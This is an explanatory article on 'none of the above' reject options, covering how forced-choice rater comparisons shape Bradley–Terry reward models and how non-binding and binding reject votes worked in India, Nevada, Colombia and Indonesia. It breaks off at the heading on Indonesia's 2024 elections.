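# A "none of the above" option in human preference comparisons and its effect on reward models

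## Forced choice, reward models and what a comparison can teach

A "none of the above" option, or reject option, lets a person reject every candidate on a ballot or every answer in a comparison of AI outputs. Voters in India, Colombia and the US state of Nevada have this option, as do the fans who vote on the Hugo Awards for science fiction. Raters, the people paid to compare AI answers, usually do not. They must make a forced choice, which means naming the better answer even when every answer is bad.

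AI developers use these comparisons to build reward models. A reward model gives each answer a score, and developers use the scores to train or steer another model, typically a chatbot. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) calls this the standard approach to aligning a language model with human preferences. The reward model will lack any information that a forced choice leaves out, unless that information comes from another source.

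### From a rater's pick to a score

The procedure used to train InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, is typical. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. A language model writes between four and nine answers to a prompt, meaning a user's request, and a rater ranks them from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. These pairs are used to train the reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and one answer and outputs a single number. Training adjusts the network until the higher-ranked answer in each pair tends to get the higher number. About 40 contractors did the labelling, and the reward model's training set covered some 33,000 prompts.

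A formula has to connect the numbers to the picks. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts who will win. The training loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual pick:

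$$\text{loss} = -\log P(\text{winner} \succ \text{loser}).$$

A model that gave the winner a 73% probability of being preferred has a loss of 0.31, and one that gave it 27% has a loss of 1.31. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls the formula the default objective for reward modelling from pairwise data.

Developers use a reward model's scores in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. In best-of-N, the language model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest score, with no further training of the language model. Sparrow, a dialogue agent that DeepMind described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents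 via targeted human judgements* (2022), chose this way among eight answers, four of them based on web search results. Its score combined a reward model for preferences with another for rule-following.

### Why forced choice fixes only the gap between scores

The Bradley–Terry formula contains the difference $r_A - r_B$ and nothing else about the two scores. Add the same number $c$ to every score for a prompt, and

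$$(r_A + c) - (r_B + c) = r_A - r_B.$$

Scores of 1 and 0 predict a 73% chance that the first answer wins, and so do scores of −2 and −3. If the first answer does win, the loss is 0.31 in both cases, so training does not favour either set of scores. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves that adding a constant $c$ to every score for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, even if $c$ differs between prompts, and concludes that the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary for each prompt.

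Statisticians call a model identifiable if infinite and exhaustive samples would suffice to recover its parameters, as *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) explains. Even infinitely many forced choices would not make Bradley–Terry scores identifiable, because they would determine every difference between scores within a prompt but not the scores' overall level.

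A forced choice records which answer the rater prefers, but not whether either answer is fit to show a user. For example, a rater might compare two wrong answers about the boiling point of water, with A off by 5 degrees and B off by 50, and then two correct definitions, of which A is clearer. The rater picks A both times, so the two labels are identical, even though no user should see either answer in the first pair.

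Researchers knew early on that comparisons do not fix the zero point of a reward model. Because the data leave the position of the rewards "underdetermined", Christiano and colleagues rescaled them to average zero. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all rewards by a single constant so that answers written by the raters themselves scored 0 on average. This constant does not set a separate zero for each prompt.

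Most of the time this does no harm. Best-of-N returns the same answer whatever $c$ is, since the highest score stays the highest. Reinforcement learning is a little less obvious. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting away from it, then Zhao shows that the ideal result of training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}.$$

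Adding $c$ to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator by $e^{c/\beta}$, and the factor cancels, though real training only approximates this ideal. So forced choice is enough for a developer who wants a better ordering of answers.

Ranking answers is not enough when a system must decide whether to decline to answer, try again or pass the question to a person. These decisions require judging whether the best available answer is good enough. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, point out that without this judgement, best-of-N can return the least bad of many unacceptable answers. They propose supplying it with an "outside option", a reject option with a score fixed at zero.

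### The level that trained models carry anyway

The algebra above describes the loss, but a trained network may do better than the loss requires. Because one set of weights scores every prompt, differences in scores between prompts could be informative. An early hint came from GopherCite, a DeepMind system that backs its answers with quotations. Its reward model predicted pairwise preferences, yet *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) reports that a single score threshold for all questions worked well for deciding when to reply "I don't know" instead of answering.

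Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured the effect directly in *Poolwise*. They took 378 prompts with four answers each from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They pooled all the answers, kept the 30% that a reward model scored highest, and checked their human ratings. Using raw scores, each of six reward models selected answers with an average rating between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted from each score the model's average score on other, separately generated answers to the same prompt. This keeps the ranking within each prompt but removes much of the difference in score level between prompts. The average rating of the selected answers fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

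So the raw levels held information about quality. Three of the six models had learned from pairwise preferences, and their losses ranged from 0.15 to 0.33, at least as large as those of the models that had learned from ratings. One of the three has no documented exposure to HelpSteer in its training, so the result is harder to attribute to leaked data. Models trained on forced choices therefore end up with some information about quality, even though the training objective does not teach it.

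A score cut-off chosen on one dataset may not carry over to another. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a cut-off that kept 30% of answers on one half of HelpSteer. It kept 26 to 35% on the other half, but on HelpSteer2, a later dataset, it kept 46 to 60% for five of the six models. Some of that increase may reflect better answers, since those in HelpSteer2 come from different sources, but a developer who saw only the scores could not tell how much.

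Teaching the level explicitly also helps. In a further experiment, the same researchers trained otherwise matched models with and without the average human rating for each prompt as a target. At the larger of two sizes, the models with the target selected answers rated 0.12 points higher. The models without it were slightly better at picking the preferred answer within a prompt, 76.1% against 75.3%. Ranking answers and estimating their quality are partly separate skills, so a test of one can miss a failure of the other.

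### Four verdicts that are easy to confuse

A rater may have several reasons for not wanting to pick a winner, and these call for different treatment in training. A rejection means that the answer falls below the rater's acceptance threshold, the minimum quality that person will accept.

| Verdict | What the rater means | Evidence about order | Evidence about acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject all | No answer is good enough | None | Every answer is below the threshold |
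| Tie | The answers are equally good | The scores should be close | None |
| Cannot judge | The rater lacks the knowledge or information to compare | None | None |
| Abstention | The rater gives no verdict | None | None |

Ties and rejections cause the most confusion, because raters tend to mark bad pairs as ties when the form has no reject option. In one task, Christiano and colleagues had raters compare short clips of a simulated pendulum that was supposed to point upwards. Their instructions warned of "a lot of ties where the pendulum has fallen", so raters recorded two failures as a tie. OpenAI similarly instructed raters in the final evaluation of InstructGPT to mark two answers as tied if the answers were harmful in different ways and the rater could not tell which was more likely to hurt someone.

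In the data, a tie between two bad answers looks the same as a tie between two excellent ones. The usual method, which Knox and colleagues also follow, counts a tie as half a win for each side. The loss is then lowest when the two scores are equal, whether both are 5 or both are −5. There are more careful treatments, such as the 1967 extension of Bradley–Terry that *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) mentions, but even with these, a tie is not evidence that either answer is acceptable.

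A rater who chooses "cannot judge" has looked at the pair and reported a problem, which a developer can act on, for instance by sending a medical question to a doctor. Abstention is harder to interpret, because a rater might skip an item out of confusion, distaste or because their shift is ending.

An annotator who thinks two answers both give the wrong boiling point may still know which is closer. If the form offers "reject all" as an alternative to picking a winner, an annotator who chooses it can't record that preference. A form that has the annotator choose the better answer first, and then say whether it is good enough, would record both judgments.

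### How early projects handled unusable pairs

In the 2017 experiments, raters watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, of simulated robots or Atari games. They could prefer one clip, call a tie or click "can't tell". Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a win for each clip and left pairs marked "can't tell" out of the database. They also discouraged that answer by asking raters, in the Atari instructions, to use it only when they were really confused.

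For InstructGPT, raters ranked several answers at once. Ouyang and colleagues asked them to skip prompts where the task was very unclear, using a Skip button on the labelling form. They also encouraged raters to tie answers of similar quality, then dropped those ties before training the reward model. Raters also scored each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7 and marked whether it was inappropriate for a customer assistant. OpenAI was therefore already collecting judgements of something close to acceptability, but the reward model's loss used only the rankings.

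Sparrow went further by adding a reject option. Its raters usually chose among two to five replies, and they could mark all of them as bad. According to *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, the training loss then treated a "phantom" reply with a score of 0 as the winner, which pushed the scores of the real replies below zero. The phantom was included only in comparisons that ended in rejection, so the loss never required a winning reply to score above 0. Another term in the loss kept scores centred on zero, so 0 represented an average reply rather than a minimum standard. Raters could also abstain by skipping tasks for their own well-being, without penalty, and skipping a task recorded no judgement of the replies.

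How useful a reject option is to a reward model depends on whether it changes the order that the model learns and whether it adds a level of acceptability, a score above which an answer is good enough. The order might change if developers throw away the rejected pairs, or if people choose differently between A and B when they can refuse both. Bradley–Terry and related models assume that adding an option leaves the odds between the existing ones unchanged, which is known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Unlike forced choices, rejections can establish a level of acceptability, provided that developers keep them in the training data and raters mean roughly the same thing by them.

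## India and Nevada: a vote for no candidate that is counted but cannot win

In India and Nevada the reject option is non-binding. Officials count and publish the rejections, but the candidate with the most votes takes office even if more people voted to reject everyone. With a binding option, a win for rejection changes the outcome, as in Colombia, where it forces a new election.

Non-binding votes are easier to interpret in one respect, because the people who cast them cannot be trying to force a new election. India also offers unusually detailed evidence on whether people who reject every candidate would otherwise have picked one or given no verdict, a question that matters for reward models.

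### The argument from consent

Supporters of a reject option often argue from consent:

1. A government has authority over people only if they consent to it.
2. In a representative democracy, people give that consent by electing someone.
3. A "yes" counts as consent only if the person could have said "no".
4. A ballot that lists only candidates has several ways to say "yes" and no way to say "no".
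5. So the ballot must offer a way to refuse all the candidates.

Voters who dislike every candidate can stay at home, which is a possible objection to step 4. But people also stay at home because they are ill, busy or content with whoever wins, so low turnout does not measure how many rejected every candidate. A vote for a fringe candidate with no chance of winning is also ambiguous, because it looks the same as real support.

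The bigger problem is that the argument requires a binding option, which India and Nevada do not offer. If a hospital form had a box marked "I refuse this operation", but the surgeon counted the ticked boxes and then operated on everyone, patients could not withhold consent. Voters cannot withhold it either if their refusal has no effect on who takes office. Anyone who accepts step 3 should therefore conclude that a non-binding option does not solve the problem.

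A binding option gives voters more power to withhold consent, but that power is still limited. One voter's refusal changes nothing unless enough others refuse too, so only the electorate as a whole can withhold consent. Someone must also govern until a new election produces a winner, and voters may not have consented to that person either.

Defenders of the non-binding option can reply that a recorded refusal is still useful. Parties can learn from the count how many people went to the polls but wanted none of their candidates, and a secret ballot lets people refuse without fear of the consequences. This is a good reason to have the option, but it is an argument about information rather than consent, so its strength depends on whether the information is clear and whether parties act on it. Only the argument about information applies to raters, since a chatbot does not need their consent to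 answer.

### How India's ballot got the option

A voter with a paper ballot can refuse every candidate without telling anyone, by leaving the ballot blank or spoiling it. The electronic voting machines that India phased in between 1999 and 2004 had a button for each candidate but none for a blank vote. To record a refusal, a voter had to tell the clerk at the polling station, who wrote it in the voter ledger and took the voter's thumbprint (Ujhelyi, Chatterjee and Szabó, 2020, *None Of The Above*).

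This procedure, known as Rule 49-O, took away the secret ballot from anyone who used it. Voters who refused to choose a candidate had to tell the polling staff and leave a signed record, though votes for a candidate stayed private. A voter who feared a local party boss had good reason to pick a candidate or stay at home.

The People's Union for Civil Liberties (PUCL), a campaign group, challenged the arrangement in the Supreme Court in 2004. In September 2013, the Court ruled for the group in *PUCL v. Union of India* and ordered the Election Commission to add a "None of the Above" (NOTA) button. The judges relied on the secrecy of the ballot and, as the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) notes, on the voter's freedom of expression.

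The Court also expected the option to raise turnout, which Ujhelyi and colleagues describe as the Court's main stated goal, and to put pressure on parties. News Arena India quotes the judgment's claim that negative voting would send "clear signals to political parties and their candidates". Chief Justice P. Sathasivam predicted that parties would gradually have to put forward people known for their integrity.

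Indian law already recognised a right to refrain from voting, and the Court ordered the NOTA button so that people at the polling station could use that right in secret. This did not require a rule that NOTA could win. Abstentions had never affected who won, so NOTA votes do not either. The Election Commission confirmed that the leading candidate wins even if NOTA gets more votes. It also leaves NOTA votes out when it decides whether a losing candidate forfeits the deposit paid to stand.

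In one village election in Maharashtra, NOTA received 627 of the 849 votes, but a candidate with 120 votes became village head. After several results like this, the state's election commission announced in 2018 that it would rerun municipal elections that NOTA won. The non-binding rule remained in place for state and national elections.

### Petitions to strengthen the option

Campaigners have asked the Supreme Court to make NOTA binding in those elections too. The Court turned down petitions from 2016 and 2017, saying the idea was unworkable and elections were "a very serious and expensive business". In April 2024 it agreed to examine another petition, from the motivational speaker Shiv Khera, and asked the Election Commission to respond. According to Lokmat Times (2024), Khera wants the commission to cancel the result and hold a fresh election wherever NOTA wins a majority.

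A separate case concerns seats with only one candidate. Section 53(2) of the 1951 Representation of the People Act lets officials declare a lone candidate elected without a poll, so nobody in that seat can vote for NOTA. ThePrint reports that the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, a think tank in New Delhi, has asked the Court to narrow the provision or strike it down. LawChakra's *Supreme Court vs Centre* reports that the government called the question "academic" because uncontested elections had been rare since 1991, while Vidhi counted 26 of them.

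The judges showed some sympathy at first. In April 2025, Justice Surya Kant suggested that a lone candidate might need a minimum share of the vote, perhaps 10 or 15%, according to The Wire. Jain (2025) reports in *Can Voters Be Denied NOTA Option In Elections With Only One Candidate?* that the Court asked in August whether the "invisible will" of voters who did not want the only candidate should be defeated.

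By February 2026, with Kant now Chief Justice, the Court had become more doubtful. Roy reports in *Has NOTA improved quality of leaders?* that the Court worried that refusing to seat a lone candidate would leave the seat vacant, since NOTA "is not a person and cannot fill a seat". The judges described the 2013 ruling as an attempt to encourage participation and let voters express dissatisfaction, not to invalidate results. Justice Joymalya Bagchi asked whether the option had improved the quality of elected leaders. The Court postponed the case to April 2026, and the old rule remained in force.

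India's 2024 national election suggests what a poll with a lone candidate might reveal. In the city of Indore, an opposition candidate withdrew at the last moment. The winner received 1,226,751 votes and NOTA came second with 218,674, its highest total in any constituency until then. Without a poll, the same person would have won, but officials would have had no record that these voters had rejected every candidate.

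### Nevada's "None of These Candidates"

Nevada has listed "None of These Candidates" on its ballots for president and statewide offices such as governor since 1975. Under state law, the named candidate with the most votes wins, even if "None of These Candidates" gets more. The option has usually received between 0.5 and 5% of the vote in general elections, but it has come first in several party primaries.

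"None of These Candidates" first received the most votes in the 1976 Republican primary for Nevada's seat in the US House of Representatives. It received 16,097 votes, Walden Earhart 9,831 and Dart Anthony 8,097. Earhart became the nominee and lost the general election to the sitting Democrat, Jim Santini. In the 2014 Democratic primary for governor, the option led with 30% of the vote, and Robert Goodman won the nomination with 25%.

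In 2012 the Republican National Committee, worried about losing votes in a close presidential race, sued to remove Nevada's "none of the above" option. The committee argued that the option was unconstitutional because it could get the most votes and still not win. Nevada's attorney general answered that a vote for it was a protest meant to send a message and had the same effect on the outcome as not voting. A district judge sided with the Republicans, but an appeals court kept the option on the ballot and dismissed the lawsuit in 2013.

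The Republicans' worry is hard to check from vote totals, because the totals don't show what people who chose the option would have done without it. In 1998 Harry Reid, a Democrat, kept a US Senate seat by 428 votes over John Ensign, while 8,125 people chose "None of These Candidates". If all those people had instead voted for Reid or Ensign, Ensign would have needed about 53% of them to win. But many might have skipped the race, and then Ensign would have needed a larger share of the rest.

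### What Indian voters would have done without the option

Ujhelyi and colleagues studied that question in India. Voting is secret, so they had no individual ballots to work with and began by comparing states. Indian states elect their assemblies about every five years, but on different schedules, so a state that voted in May 2013 had no NOTA button, while one that voted in November did. If NOTA brought new people to the polls, turnout should have risen more in the states that voted after the ruling.

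Their larger dataset covers 6,685 constituency elections in 25 states between 2006 and 2014, of which 1,176 offered NOTA. After adjusting for differences such as income and education, the researchers estimate that NOTA raised turnout by about 3 percentage points. In a smaller comparison of the same 723 constituencies in five states from 2008 to 2013, the estimated rise was 1.2 points, which is not statistically significant. They put the effect at 2 to 3 points and call the evidence suggestive.

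One reason to prefer the lower end of that range is that only about 1% of eligible voters chose NOTA in the larger dataset. A gain of 3 points would mean that the button also drew in many people who then voted for a candidate. The margin of error includes a gain of 1 point, which would fit the simpler explanation that most NOTA voters used to stay at home.

The researchers also considered whether people were choosing NOTA by mistake, or in the false belief that it could cancel the result. If so, its share should fall as voters get used to it. But in the 2014 national election, NOTA received 1.28% of the vote in states that had already used it in 2013 and 1.09% elsewhere.

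#### A model of the choice

A change in turnout does not show which candidates lost votes to NOTA. For this the researchers adapted a method that economists developed to study car sales. It treats candidates as products and constituencies as markets, and it infers people's tastes from the total sales of each product. The value of candidate $j$ to voter $i$ in constituency $c$ is

$$U_{ijc} = \beta_i x_{jc} + \xi_{jc} + \varepsilon_{ijc}.$$

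Here $x_{jc}$ lists the candidate's known traits, such as party, age, gender and caste, and $\beta_i$ is the weight voter $i$ puts on each. The term $\xi_{jc}$ covers any general appeal not recorded in the data, and $\varepsilon_{ijc}$ is a random element. NOTA is another candidate in the model, and its only trait is being NOTA. The outside option is abstention.

Each voter takes the alternative with the highest value. Write $V_{ij}$ for the value of option $j$ to voter $i$, without the random part and measured relative to abstaining. The probability of choosing $j$ is then

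$$P_i(j) = \frac{e^{V_{ij}}}{1+\sum_{q} e^{V_{iq}}},$$

where the sum runs over all the candidates and NOTA, and the 1 stands for abstention, since $e^0 = 1$. With just two candidates and no way to abstain, this becomes the Bradley–Terry formula.

Averaging these probabilities over a constituency's voters gives a predicted vote share for every option. The researchers fitted the model to make these shares match the real results. They let preferences vary with literacy, rural work and minority status, using census data on who lives in each constituency. They then removed NOTA from the simulated ballot in the 520 constituencies that had offered it in 2013, kept everything else the same, and recalculated the votes.

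Letting preferences vary turned out to be crucial. If all voters in a constituency had the same weights, the formula would obey the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Deleting NOTA would then send its votes to abstention and to each candidate in proportion to their existing shares. Ujhelyi and colleagues ran this simpler version for comparison:

| Where NOTA's votes would go | Same preferences for all | Preferences vary |
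|---|---|---|
| Abstention | 31% | 69% |
| The two largest parties | 61% | 23% |
| All other candidates | 8% | 8% |

The percentages follow from the vote changes the study reports. The simpler model's estimate of the share of NOTA voters who would otherwise have stayed at home is less than half the richer model's, and statistical tests favoured the richer model. Bradley–Terry reward models make the same simplifying assumption as the simpler model, so they could make similar errors when a reject option draws its votes unevenly.

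#### Mostly abstainers, and few changed winners

In the average constituency, an estimated 68% of NOTA voters would have abstained without the option. Other versions of the model give figures between 63 and 69%. The implied gain in turnout is 1.08 percentage points, close to the smaller of the two estimates from the comparison between states. This agreement is reassuring because that comparison does not rely on the model.

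The other third or so would have voted for candidates, and Ujhelyi and colleagues describe these votes as scattered. About three quarters of them would have gone to India's two largest parties, the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) and the Indian National Congress, but these are rivals, so the votes would largely have cancelled out. In a typical constituency, the candidate who lost the most votes to NOTA lost the votes of only 0.28% of eligible voters.

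As a result, NOTA changed the winner in 2 of the 520 constituencies, or 0.4%. NOTA votes outnumbered the winning margin in 43 constituencies, so counting each of those as a race that NOTA decided would overstate its effect about twentyfold. People are tempted to count Nevada's 1998 Senate race the same way.

Small radical parties, such as the JGP, which wanted the death penalty for corruption, got relatively more of their support from would-be NOTA voters. Even so, NOTA took less than 2% of any party's votes, so nearly all of these parties' supporters chose them for some other reason. This is evidence that votes for fringe parties are not usually protests.

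The study offers less support for the hope that NOTA would lead to better candidates. In the comparison between states, the option was associated with a drop of about three candidates per constituency, from an average of 11, mostly among independents and small parties. The number of serious contenders barely changed, and the closeness of races did not change. The study did not test whether parties chose better people, the question Justice Bagchi raised in 2026.

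Parties may also struggle to tell why voters reject every candidate. India reserves some constituencies for candidates from historically disadvantaged castes and tribes. According to the model, voters from outside these groups are up to 4.4 percentage points more likely to choose NOTA there than elsewhere. Ujhelyi and colleagues suggest that these voters feel unrepresented, but they could also be expressing prejudice against the only people allowed to stand, and the vote count alone cannot distinguish between these motives.

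### What happens when everyone must vote

Indian politicians have repeatedly proposed compulsory voting, and the state of Gujarat tried to introduce it for local elections in 2015 before its High Court struck the law down. Ujhelyi and colleagues used their model to simulate compulsory voting in the 520 elections, with and without NOTA. They removed abstention from the list of choices and assumed that everyone would comply.

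Compulsory voting is the election rule that most closely matches the position of a rater who must answer. It is a forced choice between candidates unless the ballot includes NOTA, which lets voters meet the requirement by answering "none of them."

| Effect of compulsory voting | With NOTA | Without NOTA |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible voters who had abstained | 25.1% | 26.2% |
| Eligible voters choosing NOTA afterwards | 8.5% | not available |
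| Constituencies with a new winner | 78 (15%) | 117 (22.5%) |
| Net seats for Congress | +24 | +31 |
| Net seats for the BJP | −32 | −49 |

When abstainers had to vote and NOTA was available, NOTA's share rose from 1.6 to 8.5% of eligible voters, and it came first in one constituency. The increase of 6.9 points equals a little over a quarter of the people who had been abstaining. The other abstainers, nearly three quarters, voted for a candidate even though they could have chosen NOTA.

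Without NOTA, every former abstainer had to vote for a candidate, and the winner changed in 50% more constituencies than with NOTA. The forced votes were spread unevenly among the parties. The JGP and another fringe party, the BYS, more than doubled their totals, compared with increases of 83% and 75% when NOTA was available. Forced choices can therefore shift a result in a particular direction, and a reject option can reduce the shift without removing it.

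The exact numbers are uncertain because no one has observed these voters under compulsory voting. The estimates of what abstainers would do are based on how vote shares vary between constituencies with different populations. Some people would surely pay a fine and stay at home, and others might press the first button they saw. The direction of the effect is still plausible, since Ujhelyi and colleagues cite laboratory elections in which the share of votes for a reject option almost doubled when voting became compulsory.

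The 39 extra changes of winner are also not necessarily errors, because a reluctant voter may have a real preference between two disliked candidates, as a rater may between two wrong answers. The simulation cannot show how many forced votes reflect a real preference and how many are close to random. This matters for a reward model because a sincere choice between two bad answers helps it learn which is better, while a random one only adds noise.

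## Colombia and Indonesia: elections rerun when voters reject every candidate

In Colombia and Indonesia, if enough voters choose the reject option, none of the candidates takes office and officials hold a rerun. Some voters therefore reject every candidate to get a rerun, often hoping it will include someone who is missing from the ballot.

### Designing a rerun rule

Lawmakers have to set the share of the vote that triggers a rerun. Suppose 40% of voters choose "none of the above", 35% choose candidate A and 25% choose candidate B. If "none of the above" only needs more votes than any candidate, there is a rerun. If it needs an absolute majority (more than half of the votes), A takes office with 35%. The two rules differ only when more than one candidate stands, because an option that beats a lone candidate always has more than half of the votes.

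Lawmakers must then decide whether the defeated candidates may stand again. Barring them forces parties to find new candidates, but it also gives rivals a reason to campaign for rejection, since that can remove a strong opponent from the rerun. Without a bar, voters may have to choose among the same candidates again.

Lawmakers can also limit the number of reruns. Otherwise, a post could go years without an elected holder. If there is a limit, the last round must produce a winner, so the reject option is non-binding in that round, as it is in India.

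Someone also has to govern until the rerun. The outgoing mayor can stay in office if the first vote takes place well before the old term ends. Otherwise the government usually appoints an unelected acting official.

### Colombia's rule and the argument over its threshold

Colombian ballots have a box for a blank vote (*voto en blanco*), which officials count separately from spoiled and unmarked ballots. A constitutional reform in 2003 made the blank vote binding. MOE's *Elecciones atípicas en el municipio de Bello (Antioquia)* (2011), a report by Colombian election observers, reproduces Article 258 of the constitution, which requires a rerun when blank votes are a majority of the valid votes. The rule covers governors, mayors, elected assemblies and the first round of presidential elections. For a post held by one person, none of the original candidates may stand again, although their parties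 may field new ones. Only one rerun is allowed, so if blank votes win that too, the candidate with the most votes takes office.

Members of Congress disagreed about the threshold for a rerun, according to *El voto en blanco en la competencia por el poder* (Palacio Vélez, 2019), a study based on congressional records, press reports and interviews with local politicians. Jorge Franco Pineda wanted a rerun whenever blank votes came first. He imagined an election with 10 million voters in which 4 million voted blank and the leading candidate received 2 million or slightly more. Under an absolute-majority rule, that candidate would win with about half as many votes as the blank option. Opponents replied that a lower threshold would give the blank vote too much weight, and one thought the blank vote could never win anyway.

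Omar Flórez Vélez worried instead that in a small town, a powerful politician who had missed the registration deadline could campaign for the blank vote, force a rerun and then stand in it. César Negret Mosquera added that small groups could combine to block a candidate, who would then be barred from the rerun.

Congress chose to require an absolute majority for a rerun, which prevented reruns in the Florida and Maní mayoral races in 2019. The blank vote came first in both races but received less than half of the valid votes.

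### Bello: 57% voted blank, and the same political family won

Bello, a city of about half a million people next to Medellín, held the best-known of these elections on 30 October 2011. Germán Londoño of the Conservative Party was the only candidate for mayor. Palacio Vélez (2018), in *Incidencia de los partidos políticos en el triunfo del voto en blanco*, attributes the lack of opponents to deals between parties. The Suárez family dominated the local Conservatives and had controlled the mayor's office since 2003. The Liberal Party's candidate withdrew at the deadline, and the party backed Londoño.

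Luz Imelda Ochoa, a paediatrician, tried to stand as an independent. According to MOE, she needed 50,000 signatures and submitted 66,840, but officials accepted only 27,562. Opponents of the Suárez family then campaigned for the blank vote.

The Registraduría Nacional del Estado Civil's *Resolución número 12715 de 2011* (2011) gives the final count as 60,931 blank votes out of 107,511 valid votes, or 56.7%. Londoño received the other 46,580. Spoiled and unmarked ballots did not count as valid. MOE's slightly different preliminary figures include 3,811 spoiled and 13,836 unmarked ballots. If those had counted towards the total, the blank vote would have had 48.7% and there would have been no rerun.

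Parties had ten days to nominate new candidates, and six people stood in the rerun on 18 December. Londoño could not stand, so the Conservatives chose Carlos Alirio Muñoz, who also belonged to the Suárez family's political group. Ochoa stood for the Liberals and presented herself as the leader of the blank vote. Palacio Vélez reports that Muñoz won by 35,891 votes to 29,127.

Muñoz received over 10,000 fewer votes than Londoño had in defeat. But Ochoa's total was less than half of the earlier blank vote, so at least 31,800 people who had voted blank did not vote for her. They may have stayed at home, chosen another candidate or voted for Muñoz. A majority had rejected Londoño without agreeing on a replacement, and their blank votes contained no information about whom they preferred instead.

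### Three smaller towns, and a prediction that came true

Palacio Vélez also reconstructs mayoral reruns in Susa, Cabrera and Tinjacá. In all four places, politicians or local leaders organised the campaign for the blank vote.

| Town and year of first vote | Who campaigned for the blank vote | Who won the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Susa, 2003 | Guillermo Almanza, a disqualified candidate, and his allies | Luis Eduardo Robayo, an ally who had broken with Almanza |
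| Cabrera, 2003 | Local parties and residents who opposed two outside candidates | Hernando Suescún, a candidate with broad local support |
| Bello, 2011 | Opponents of the Suárez family, who had no candidate | Carlos Alirio Muñoz, the Suárez family's new candidate |
| Tinjacá, 2015 | Félix Sierra, a disqualified candidate, and his team | Félix Sierra |

The election in Tinjacá went much as Flórez Vélez had predicted. The electoral authorities disqualified Sierra because his wife had resigned from a public post a day too late. His lawyer suggested campaigning for the blank vote. The blank option received 1,037 votes, or 53%, against 492 and 419 for the two candidates. Sierra was allowed to stand in the rerun and registered the same programme as before. He won with 74 more votes than the blank option had received, while blank votes fell to no more than eight. Most of the people who had voted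 blank probably did so to support Sierra, since they could not vote for him.

In Susa, a court ruling removed Almanza about two weeks before the election. His allies campaigned for the blank vote for only three days, and it won with 1,872 votes. Almanza then put his wife forward for the rerun. Robayo, who had helped lead the blank campaign, ran against her and won by 1,395 votes to 975. Organising the successful blank campaign therefore did not let Almanza decide who won the rerun.

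Cabrera is the clearest case of voters using the option to avoid a bad set of candidates. FARC guerrillas had threatened the town's officials, and the mayor had been murdered. Nobody stood in the first three attempted elections, and the two candidates in the fourth came from outside the town. Residents quietly organised a blank vote, which won. They then held a town assembly, six candidates came forward, and Cabrera elected a mayor in 2004.

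### Indonesia's empty box

In local elections, Indonesia offers a reject option only when a single pair of candidates is standing, one for the top post and one for deputy. Voters choose between the pair and an empty column on the ballot, known as the *kotak kosong* or empty box. Under a 2016 law, the pair needs more than half of the valid votes. If it falls short, the government appoints an acting official until a new election, in which the losers may stand again. The law has no equivalent of Colombia's final round. But if two or more pairs enter the rerun, the empty box is removed and voters can no longer reject them all.

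#### Makassar, 2018

The empty box won for the first time in Makassar, the capital of South Sulawesi. The Constitutional Court of Indonesia's *Losing Due to Blank Boxes, Makassar Regional Election Challenged* (2018) records that officials had approved two pairs of candidates. The sitting mayor, Mohammad Ramdhan Pomanto, led one pair, and Munafri Arifuddin led the other. The election commission cancelled Pomanto's candidacy after courts ruled that he had used his office to help his campaign.

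Arifuddin was therefore the only candidate. Asia Times (2018) reports that nine of Indonesia's ten parties backed him and that his uncle was the country's vice president. He received 264,245 votes, while the empty box received 300,795, or 53.2%, according to Kompas' *not an ordinary blank box* (2018). Sixteen places held one-candidate elections that year, and Makassar was the only one where the empty box won.

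Pomanto's supporters had an obvious reason to vote for the box, so its total combines dislike of Arifuddin with support for a rival who was not on the ballot. Arifuddin's side went to the Constitutional Court, alleging that civil servants had improperly influenced the vote. The city's election supervisors disputed this (Constitutional Court of Indonesia, *KPU*, 2018), and the result stood.

The rerun took place in December 2020. Pomanto won with about 41% of the vote, and Arifuddin came second among four candidates. Pomanto's previous term had ended in May 2019, so acting mayors ran the city for 21 months.

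Arifuddin, who had lost to an empty box in 2018, stood against other candidates in 2024 and won with 319,112 votes, or 54.7%, according to the city election commission's formal declaration (KPU Kota Makassar, *Penetapan Pasangan Calon Walikota dan Wakil Walikota Terpilih Kota Makassar Tahun 2024*, 2025). Opinions may have changed, but many voters in 2018 were probably objecting more to the lack of a choice, or to Pomanto's removal, than to Arifuddin himself.

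#### Pangkalpinang and Bangka, 2024

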